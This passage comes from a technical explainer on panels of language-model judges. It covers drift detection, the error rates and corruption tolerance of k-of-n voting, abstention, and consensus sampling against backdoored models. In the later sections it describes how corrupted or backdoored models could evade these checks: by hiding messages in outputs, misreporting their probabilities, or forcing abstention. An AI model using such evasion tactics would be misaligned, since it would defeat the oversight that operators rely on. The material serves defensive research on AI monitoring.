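To detect shared drift, an operator needs a reference that does not drift with the panel. The simplest is a fixed set of items with known labels, which the panel rescores at regular intervals. If the median on these items rises by one point, the panel has become one point harsher on them, even if its members still agree. Users cannot add items to the set, so a baseline taken from it is also safe from the step-by-step attack.

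A small test set can be enough to detect large shifts. In Sunkavalli's study, comparing two versions on the same 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts, and the smallest shift required about 100 essays. Sunkavalli also had every judge rescore 12 fixed essays three times during the study. This check detected that a provider had withdrawn one model, but any failed call would have revealed that too. It found no silent change in the other judges, so its ability to detect one remains unproven.

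Zhang and Yang propose a check on a replacement judge with 48 reference items and about 200 calls. It asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge still distinguish good items from bad ones? If more than half of its scores are the same, or it barely separates the two groups, the operator should not use it.
2. Does it rank the items differently, by more than the same version does when it scores them twice? If so, the operator should rescore past items or keep the old version.
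3. Do more than 10% of the items end up on the other side of the threshold? If so, a correction to the scores may be enough.

They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the check needs testing on other replacements. Estimates of a shift from reference items can also be too high or too low. For Gemma, the shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the reference items and 0.11 on the wider set of proposals. For GPT, it was 0.45 on the reference items and 0.73 on the wider set, where 33% of decisions changed instead of 12.5%. A correction based on the reference items reduced that 33% to 19%.

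Fixed reference items reveal changes in the panel's members but not in the traffic. A panel that nobody has updated will score last year's reference items as it did last year, even if every member now misjudges items that use new slang. The operator therefore also needs people to label a sample of recent items. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* likewise recommends checking score thresholds against current human decisions for each model version.

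| What changed | Comparison between members | Fixed reference items | Newly labelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's model | detects it | detect it | detect it |
| Most members' models, in the same direction | may blame a sound member | detect it | detect it |
| Items, misleading one member | detects it | miss it | detect it |
| Items, misleading all members equally | misses it | miss it | detect it |

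The table assumes that the changes and samples are large enough and that the members have not learned the reference items. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of their texts, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. An operator should keep the reference items private and replace some from time to time, scoring old and new items together so that the results remain comparable.

Replacing one member at a time keeps each change within the rank bound, but a series of small changes can still move the median far. Suppose the operator accepts a new version if it scores the reference items at most 0.5 points above the panel's current median, and in the worst case every new version scores exactly 0.5 above it. The median then rises by 0.5 after every three replacements, and a harmless item that first scored 2 reaches 5 after 18 replacements. If all five members changed as often as Opus did in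 2026, that would take about six months. The operator can prevent this by comparing each new version with the reference scores from the day they set the threshold, instead of with the current median.

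## Worst-case accuracy against false rejections

An operator can require fewer flags than a majority to reject an item if missed violations are the greater concern, or more if wrong rejections are. These k-of-n rules range from k = 1, where any flag rejects an item, to k = n, where every member must flag it. The choice of k also determines how many corrupted members the panel can tolerate.

### What each extra flag costs

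Suppose each of five honest members flags 5% of acceptable items and 80% of unacceptable ones, independently of the others. With k = 1, the panel accepts an item only if nobody flags it. It therefore accepts 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of acceptable items, for a false rejection rate of 22.6%, and 0.2⁵ = 0.03% of unacceptable items. The rates for larger k come from the same binomial distribution.

| Flags needed (k) | False rejections | False acceptances |
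|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.67% |
| 3 (median) | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 67.2% |

If half of all items are unacceptable, the panel is more accurate with k = 2 than with the median (k = 3), erring on 1.5% of items rather than 3.0%. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a proof that the majority minimises errors when both classes are equally common and members are equally reliable on both. These members don't meet the second condition, because they wrongly flag only 5% of acceptable items but miss 20% of unacceptable ones. Two flags are therefore stronger evidence than three approvals.

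*Vibe Coding on Trial* measured the k = 1 rule on 492 database queries, using every possible jury from a pool of six models. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three did slightly better. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. The study did not test other values of k, so it doesn't show whether a large jury with k = 2 would be a better compromise.

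Shared errors make the rates in the table too optimistic. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) treat each vote as a hidden, normally distributed score with a cut-off, and estimate an average correlation of about 0.6 between the scores of open-weight models from different families. With that correlation, the five members above would falsely accept 3.6% of unacceptable items at k = 1, instead of 0.03%. The median's false acceptances would rise from 5.8% to 16%, and its false rejections from 0.12% to 2.6%.

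### Tolerance in both directions

Now suppose two of the five members are corrupted and do whatever is worst. They flag every acceptable item and no unacceptable one.

| Flags needed (k) | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 100% | 10.4% |
| 3 (median) | 14.3% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 100% |

With k = 3, if the two corrupted members flag an acceptable item, it is rejected when at least one of the three honest members also flags it, which happens for 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of acceptable items. If the corrupted members don't flag an unacceptable item, it is rejected only when all three honest members flag it, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time.

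Two conditions keep f corrupted members from dictating the result. They must not be able to reject an item alone, so k must exceed f. The n−f honest members must be able to reject an item without help, so k must be at most n−f. Together,

f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f

If k satisfies both conditions, the panel is right whenever all its honest members are right. For a given k, the panel therefore tolerates up to the smaller of k−1 and n−k corrupted members. With five members, that is 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 for k from 1 to 5. For odd n, the maximum is at k = (n+1)/2, so the median tolerates the most corruption when both kinds of error matter. For even n, k = n/2 and k = n/2 + 1 both give the maximum, n/2 − 1.

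With two corrupted members, the median of five is less accurate than a single honest member, which would falsely reject 5% of acceptable items and falsely accept 20% of unacceptable ones. The median has higher rates of both errors because the tolerance condition assumes that the honest members are all correct, and at least one of the three is often wrong on unacceptable items. With one corrupted member, the median's rates are 1.4% and 18.1%, much better than the single member's on false rejections and slightly better on false acceptances.

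### When violations are rare

Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are unacceptable. With five honest, independent members, the median correctly rejects 94 of these and wrongly rejects 116 acceptable items. Most of its rejections are therefore wrong, even though its false rejection rate is only 0.12%.

With k = 2, the panel correctly rejects 99 items and wrongly rejects 2,257. With k = 4, it correctly rejects 74 and wrongly rejects 3. If the members' hidden scores have a correlation of 0.6, even the median correctly rejects 84 items and wrongly rejects about 2,600. An operator may be able to accept that many false rejections if rejected items only go to a human reviewer, but probably not if the software deletes them.

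### Fourteen judges who approve too readily

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied how k affects a panel of lenient judges. They had 14 language models check model-written comments on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts labelled 5,973 comments written by six of the models and found about 7.6% of the comments invalid. Most judges approved more than 96% of valid comments but flagged less than 25% of invalid ones.

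A majority vote can make such leniency worse. If five independent members each flag 25% of violations, a majority vote flags about 10%. In the study, a majority vote caught 19.2% of invalid comments. The researchers therefore proposed a minority veto, which rejects a comment when at least four of the 14 judges flag it. The veto caught 30.9% of invalid comments and falsely rejected 4.5% of valid ones.

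AICET's project summary, *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, gives a maximum error of 17.6% for single judges, 14.8% for majority voting, 2.8% for the veto and 1.2% for a method calibrated on human labels. For each of the six models, the error is the gap between the estimated share of valid comments and the share that humans found valid. A false rejection cancels a false acceptance in this calculation, so the error is not the share of wrong decisions.

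Applied to all 5,973 comments at these rates, the veto would wrongly reject about 250, correctly reject 140 and let through 310 invalid ones. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel, the estimated share of valid comments would be 93.5%, close to the true 92.4%. But the veto would be wrong on about 9.4% of comments, while approving everything would be wrong on only 7.6%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a judge's 8 false positives and 16 false negatives left a net bias of only 4 percentage points.

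The four maximum errors also come from different conditions:

- The 17.6% came from a judge that was too strict. It approved 75.2% of one model's comments, while humans approved 92.8%.
- The 14.8% comes from data with 9.7% of verdicts missing, and the 2.8% from data after repairs had reduced this to 3.5%. With the repaired data, the majority's error was 4.8%. The appendix gives 4.4% for the veto, apparently without repairs.
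- The 1.2% is an average over held-out models, while the veto's 2.8% is the largest error among the six. Jain and colleagues do report that even the worst held-out case beat the best voting rule, but the advantage may be less than the twofold improvement they claim.

They also used the human labels to choose k = 4, so the veto's error on new models could be higher.

Other values of k would not have solved the problem. The 14 judges unanimously approved only 58% of valid comments, so setting k = 1 could have rejected as many as 42% of them. About 26% of invalid comments got past every judge, so no value of k could have caught more than 74% of them.

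If missing verdicts count as flags, as the first section recommended, a low k also makes them more likely to cause a rejection. If 9.7% of verdicts were missing even after a second request and the failures were independent, about 4% of items would have at least four missing verdicts, and the veto would automatically reject those items. An operator should therefore make the judges return verdicts more reliably before counting missing verdicts as flags at a low k.

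### Calibration against human labels

The calibrated method estimates how lenient each judge is and corrects for it. Let g be the true share of valid items, a the share of valid items that a judge approves, and b the share of invalid items that it flags. The judge then approves a share

P = ga + (1−g)(1−b)

of all items. Jain and colleagues fitted g for every model and a and b for every judge, using the 196 approval shares from 14 judges and 14 models. Human labels kept the estimates close to the known values. Without any labels, the maximum error was 15.8%. Labels for one model's comments made the method about as good as the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2%. Labelling the comments of the five models added for the study took about 200 hours of work.

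With known a and b, an operator can calculate g directly, and the same formula works for a whole panel's decisions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

g = (P + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

The denominator is close to zero if the panel barely distinguishes valid from invalid items, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable. For the four-flag veto, the denominator is 0.264, so an error of one percentage point in P changes g by 3.8 points. Too few labels can also make the correction unreliable. On one dataset in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the correction depended on only three labelled items of the rarer kind, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

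Calibration of this kind corrects only the overall rate, so an operator can estimate how many violations are in the traffic but can't identify which accepted items are violations. To improve decisions on individual items, the operator has to use the labels to choose k or the score threshold.

### Which way honest members lean

Judges differ in which error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false flags by about 14 or 20 to one, depending on the prompt, but by about five to one when the prompt included examples. These ratios also depend on how many violations the test contains, so they don't directly give the error rates an operator needs.

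A panel can also be too strict. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 computer programs. The majority was right on 82.4% of them and tended to err by rejecting correct programs. It rejected one correct program by four votes to three after a judge made a mistake in deriving the program's formula. The panel would have accepted that program if it had required five votes to reject.

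Lowering k helps only if at least one member detects the violation. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a panel of three judges sometimes took a side on claims with conflicting evidence. The judges were unanimous in 14 of the 27 cases examined, and one dissented in the other 13. Letting a single dissenter decide could have corrected at most those 13.

### Choosing k from the costs

Raising the requirement from k flags to k+1 changes the decision only on items with exactly k flags. An operator can therefore label a sample of these items to decide whether to reject them. If a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, rejecting them is better when more than 1 in 11 is unacceptable.

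Li and Hai turn this into a general rule. They measure a panel's loss as

L = false rejection rate + κ × false acceptance rate

where κ is the ratio of unacceptable to acceptable items, multiplied by the cost of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. Their rules count approvals instead of flags. In terms of flags, an operator should raise k to k+1 if exactly k flags are more than κ times as likely on an acceptable item as on an unacceptable one.

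With the five honest members from the first table and one violation per 1,000 items, the median is the best k-of-n rule if a false acceptance is between about 5.5 and 418 times as bad as a false rejection. Just below that range, k = 4 is better. Above it, k = 2 is better until the ratio reaches about 32,000. A rough estimate of the ratio is therefore often enough to choose k.

Checking one step at a time works if more flags always make a violation more likely. Li and Hai show that this condition can fail when members' errors are more strongly correlated on unacceptable items than on acceptable ones. Unanimous approval may then be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote, so the operator should calculate the loss for every k.

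For independent members with equal error rates, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, give a formula for the best k. Let p and q be the probabilities that a member flags an acceptable and an unacceptable item. With κ in place of their ratio of the two classes, which adds the costs, the best k is the following value, rounded up:

[n ln((1−p)/(1−q)) − ln κ] / ln(q(1−p)/(p(1−q)))

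In the example, κ = 1 gives 1.8, so k = 2. If one item in 1,000 is a violation and false acceptances and false rejections are equally bad, the formula gives 3.4, so k = 4. If a false acceptance is instead 100 times as bad as a false rejection, it gives 2.3, so k = 3.

The formula can also account for members that reverse their own votes. If each does so with probability α, p becomes p + α(1−2p), and q changes likewise. With κ = 1 and α = 20%, the best k rises from 2 to 3. When α is 50%, both probabilities equal one half and the votes carry no information. These reversals are milder than the worst case above, because a member that reverses a mistaken vote helps the panel.

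Li and Hai tested cost-based choices on votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, code and the truthfulness of answers. They estimated the models' error rates on half of the items and measured the loss on the other half, using five values of κ between 0.25 and 4. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 for majority voting and 52.50 when they chose k as if the members were independent. Allowing for correlation reduced it to 50.77, so most of the improvement did not require a model of shared errors. The panel was still far from accurate, since accepting everything or rejecting everything, whichever is better for each κ, would give a loss of 75 if the five values count equally.

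### Allowing for the direction of corruption

If the operator knows which way the corrupted members err, a majority of the honest members is a more natural rule than the median. When two of five members never flag anything, k = 2 requires a majority of the three honest members and gives 0.7% false rejections and 10.4% false acceptances. When two members flag everything, k = 4 gives the same rates. In general, if n−f is odd, k should be (n−f+1)/2 when f members never flag, and (n−f+1)/2 + f when f members always flag.

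But which way an attacker will push the vote is not always obvious. Someone who wants a harmful text accepted will make the corrupted members approve it. Someone who wants to cause as many errors as possible may make them flag texts instead. Kailkhura and colleagues calculate that an attacker who doesn't know k does the most damage to the average vote by flagging everything if acceptable items outnumber unacceptable ones by more than q/p. In the example, that ratio is 16 to 1.

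A wrong guess about the direction of the corruption can do a lot of harm. Suppose one item in 1,000 is a violation and a false acceptance is 100 times as harmful as a false rejection. If one member never flags anything, the errors on 100,000 items do as much harm as about 1,670 false rejections with k = 2 and 1,860 with k = 3. If that member flags everything, the figures are about 18,500 with k = 2 and 1,670 with k = 3. The operator would need to be almost certain that the member never flags anything before choosing k = 2 for this reason.

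### Moving k or moving the score threshold

If members return scores, the operator can also change the threshold at which each member flags an item. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with the same spread for acceptable and unacceptable items, and each member originally flags 5% of acceptable items and 80% of unacceptable ones. Lowering the threshold until those rates reach 14.1% and 92.1% gives the median the same false rejection rate as k = 2 had at the original threshold. Raising it far enough matches the false rejection rate of k = 4 instead.

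| Rule | False rejections, all honest | False acceptances, all honest | False rejections, two corrupted | False acceptances, two corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, original threshold | 2.3% | 0.67% | 100% | 10.4% |
| Median, lower threshold | 2.3% | 0.44% | 36.7% | 21.9% |
| Median, higher threshold | 0.003% | 28.4% | 4.3% | 76.2% |
| k = 4, original threshold | 0.003% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 100% |

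When all members are honest, the two methods are about equally accurate. When two are corrupted, changing k lets them force one kind of error every time, while changing the threshold does not. Neither version of the median is accurate then, but the honest members still influence every decision.

The operator can also set a separate threshold for each member, which corrects for differences in strictness that a single k cannot. In the medical panel from the first section, Gemma 3 27B was unusually strict on social harm, so it may need a higher threshold for that category. The operator needs only labelled acceptable items to set the thresholds so that every member wrongly flags about the same share of them, but also needs labelled violations to measure how many each member misses.

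Changing thresholds works poorly when members give only a few distinct scores. OLMo-32B, another member of that panel, nearly always gave 0, 0.2 or 0.5, so moving its threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 would change almost nothing, while moving it to 0.2 could add many flags at once. Judges that return only a yes or no have no score threshold, but their operator can change k or try a different prompt. In *UDHRBench*, adding examples to the prompt changed how the judges balanced the two errors.

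For panels with finely graded scores, it is usually better to keep the median and adjust the thresholds for each member's bias and for how serious each kind of error is. Changing k makes more sense when members return only labels, or when the operator has good evidence that corruption pushes outputs in only one direction.

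## Abstaining when members disagree

A k-of-n rule decides every item, even when the vote is 3–2. A panel can instead abstain (give no verdict) when agreement is too weak, an approach usually called *selective prediction*. The panel's coverage is the share of items it decides, and its error among decided items is the share of those it gets wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) describes selective prediction as trading coverage for reliability.

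### Four matching votes out of five

Suppose a panel of five decides only when at least four members vote the same way. One corrupted member cannot reverse such a decision (see the vote count in the second section), but it can block one by turning a 4–1 vote into a 3–2 vote.

The table uses the members from the previous section, each of which flags 5% of acceptable items and 80% of unacceptable ones. Half the items are unacceptable, and corrupted members always vote for the wrong verdict.

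| Corrupted members | Median: error | Four votes: coverage | Four votes: error among decided items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 86.1% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 62.6% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 5.6% | 100% |

With two corrupted members, the three honest ones are too few to provide four matching votes, so every decision the panel still makes is wrong. The panel makes few decisions in this case, and it errs on a much smaller share of all items than the median does. Requiring all five votes to match would preserve the guarantee against two corruptions, but the panel would decide only 55% of items even with every member honest.

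Abstaining helps only if a better-informed person or system then decides the item. If the software rejects undecided items by default, the rule is k = 2, and if it accepts them, k = 4. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends a single judge's uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation, which gives higher coverage than abstaining immediately. It sets its thresholds on labelled items, using an exact confidence limit for the error rate among accepted verdicts. For example, if a panel makes no errors on 300 labelled items that it decides, the limit puts its true error rate on such items below 1% with 95% confidence.

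### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Abstaining on disagreement does not catch mistakes that all members share. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different companies answered questions separately. All four gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of the questions in MATH-500 (mathematics), 3.0% in GPQA (graduate-level science) and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge). The most common answer was right on only 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so at least 23% of the unanimous answers there were wrong. That accuracy is surprisingly low for such strong models, and a fault in reading their answers may have inflated the share of wrong answers.

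*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) looks for other warning signs in medical question-answering. Its method examines how agreement developed over several rounds. For unanimous votes, it also checks whether the stated reasons fit together and whether the consensus survives a search for counter-evidence. Tracking how agreement developed raised the probability of ranking a correct consensus above an incorrect one from about 50% (chance) to 69.6%, which is still far from reliable.

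### Generative models as members

The panels described so far examine finished answers, so they cannot catch harm that inspection doesn't reveal. A picture may contain a hidden message, or a program may contain a planted security hole, that provably escapes inspection. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare the probabilities with which several generative models would have produced the same answer. A language model can calculate this probability for any text by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the text's successive tokens, which are word fragments.

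The method starts from a pointwise median, which takes the median of the models' probabilities for each possible answer separately. Like the class medians in an earlier section, these medians rarely add up to one, so the operator has to divide them by their total before drawing an answer.

Suppose models 1 and 2 are safe, model 3 always gives an unsafe answer C, and there are two other possible answers.

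| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Rescaled median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 0% | 36.7% | 40% | 57.1% |
| B | 29% | 59% | 0% | 29.3% | 29% | 41.4% |
| C (unsafe) | 1% | 1% | 100% | 34.0% | 1% | 1.4% |

Using the mean amounts to picking a model at random and produces C about a third of the time. The median almost eliminates C because only one model gives it a high probability.

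The rank bound explains why this works in general. If a majority S of the models is safe, the median for each answer lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give it. Kalai and colleagues define the safe models' overlap Δ as the sum of those lowest probabilities over all answers. The medians must add up to at least Δ, so rescaling multiplies them by at most 1/Δ. The probability of an unsafe answer is then at most

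(1/Δ) × the sum of the safe models' probabilities of an unsafe answer

In the example, Δ is 0.7 and the bound is 2.9%, twice the actual figure. Calculating the total for rescaling would require going through every possible answer, which is infeasible for long texts.

### The sampling algorithm

Consensus sampling avoids that calculation by drawing candidates and rejecting most of the suspicious ones. The operator chooses how many of the k models to assume are safe (s) and the maximum number of rounds (R).

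1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to this answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k.
4. Return the answer with a probability equal to this ratio.
5. If the answer is not returned, start again. After R unsuccessful rounds, abstain.

With s = 2, the algorithm accepts A with probability 0.2/0.367, or 55%, when a model proposes it. It accepts B 49% of the time and C 2.9% of the time when they are proposed. One round therefore returns A with probability 20%, B with 14.5% and C with 1%, and otherwise returns nothing. Over five rounds, the algorithm returns C with probability 2.5% and abstains with probability 11%.

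By the main theorem, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where a model's risk is its probability of giving an unsafe answer. In one round, the probability of returning a particular answer is the chance of drawing it times the ratio. This product equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the answer, so it cannot exceed the answer's average probability under the s safest models. Summing over the unsafe answers shows that the risk of one round is at most the average risk of those s models, and R rounds have at most R times that risk. In the example, the limit for five rounds is 5%.

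The theorem holds for any set of unsafe answers, so nobody has to define or recognise them. It also needs neither overlap nor a safe majority, but without those the algorithm may hardly ever answer. If Z is the probability of returning something in one round, the abstention rate is exactly (1−Z)^R. When more than half of the models are safe, it is at most

(1 − Δ/s)^R

Kalai and colleagues give a slightly tighter bound that uses the best-overlapping group of k−s+1 safe models. For three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the bound after R rounds is 0.9^R. Getting it below 5% takes 29 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to 29 times the safe models' average risk.

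No other method can improve on this trade-off in the worst case, where the safe models could be any s of the k and any answer could be unsafe. Replacing the average of the s lowest probabilities with the s-th lowest probability divided by s gives the same guarantees. With three models and s = 2, the second-lowest probability is the median, so this version draws from the rescaled median whenever it does not abstain.

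### When safe models seldom overlap

The theorem limits unsafe answers as a share of all prompts, not as a share of the answers given (the error among decided items). Suppose model 1 gives A 99% of the time, model 2 gives B 99% of the time, and each gives C otherwise. Model 3 still always gives C. The medians for A and B are now zero, so the rescaled median always produces C. Consensus sampling with five rounds abstains 95% of the time and otherwise gives C. The theorem still holds because the unsafe answer C is given on 4.9% of prompts, which is below the limit of 5%.

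A low abstention rate therefore matters for safety as well as convenience. Among the answers given, the risk is at most the safe models' average risk divided by Z. This bound is uninformative when Z is as small as that average.

Overlap is likely to be low for long texts. Suppose two safe models choose between the same two options at each of 100 points in a text, independently each time. One picks the first option 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% at a single point but only about 4% for the whole text. Real models may overlap somewhat more because they tend to continue a style once they start it. Even so, Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which language models trained by the same method had little overlap.

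Short, constrained answers overlap much more, and a panel's accept-or-reject verdicts are the extreme case. But ordinary judges make mistakes on several per cent of items, and multiplying that error rate by R makes the bound useless. In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) made a similar point about current models, which attackers can perhaps trick into giving unsafe answers 5% of the time. The guarantee is valuable for harms that a safe model would almost never produce by chance, such as a particular hidden message.

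### Safe models and honest probabilities

The operator has to choose s without knowing which models are safe. If s is 3 in the first example, the algorithm picks a model at random and returns C 34% of the time. Setting s to 1 requires only one safe model, but a single hostile model can then make the algorithm abstain by giving almost every answer a probability of zero.

The method also fails when models share a fault. If both supposedly safe models would insert the same security hole 30% of the time, their agreement makes it look acceptable. Kalai and colleagues consider their algorithm better suited to backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular prompt triggers) than to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k−s models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models.

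The probabilities must be available and true. An operator who runs open-weight models can calculate them, but many commercial services return probabilities for only a few tokens, or for none. Relying on a vendor's reports would be dangerous even if they were complete. If model 3 always proposes C but its reported probability for C is 1%, all three reported probabilities match and the algorithm accepts C every time a model proposes it. One round then returns C with probability 34% instead of 1%. The theorem rules this out by assuming that each model samples from its reported probabilities.

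### A test on hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures generated by Janus-Pro-7B from 30 prompts. Two sources sampled from the model normally, and a third hid a 20-digit number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, although with only 30 prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four.

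This was an easy case because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the third assigned a probability of one to its own picture. The results fit the formula's predicted abstention rates of 50% for one round and 6% for four. A second experiment used random 64-bit strings instead of a generative model. The algorithm suppressed long hidden messages more strongly than short ones, which safe sources often produce by chance.

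The theory also limits how much information an adversary can leak. The adversary can do no more than choose one of R answers drawn from the safe models, or choose to abstain. That choice conveys at most log₂(R+1) bits per prompt, or 2.3 bits with four rounds (R = 4). Leaks accumulate across prompts, so an adversary could eventually reveal the whole 67-bit hidden number, but this would take at least 29 prompts. The experiments did not test independently trained models that write long answers, so the method remains theoretical for them.

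### Attempts to avoid abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version of the algorithm that always answers. If R rounds fail, it chooses among the rejected candidates. In simulations with constructed unsafe models, which made up fewer than half of the total, the original algorithm abstained 72% of the time and returned an answer from a safe model 20% of the time. The new version returned an answer from a safe model 83% of the time. Much of this gain comes from counting abstentions as failures, since 72% of the original's answers came from safe models when it did not abstain.

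The new version's risk bound includes an extra term of up to (1−Z)^R. The proof treats this term as negligible, but (1−Z)^R is 95% in the example where safe models barely overlap. Kalai and colleagues had already proved that any method that never abstains, however it chooses among rejected candidates, has a worst-case risk factor of at least 1/Z, which is 100 in that example.

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) combines models one token at a time, so the models need to overlap only on the next token. The models are copies of one base model, fine-tuned on data from different suppliers. If all the copies raise a token's probability, the rule keeps the smallest increase, and if all lower it, the smallest decrease. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability. With two copies, this is the median of the copies' and the base model's probabilities, which the rule then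 rescales. If the base model and one copy give a token 10% and the other copy gives it 60%, the median is 10%, while the mean of the two copies is 35%.

In one experiment, Narang and colleagues taught two copies of a model to end every response with a joke, and taught each copy to begin with a different unwanted word. They then trained a new model on the combined model's responses, and report that this suppressed unwanted behaviour while keeping what the copies had in common. The method depends on a trustworthy base model, because that model decides whenever the copies disagree. The theorem for whole answers does not carry over to this method, since small risks at each token can accumulate over a long text.
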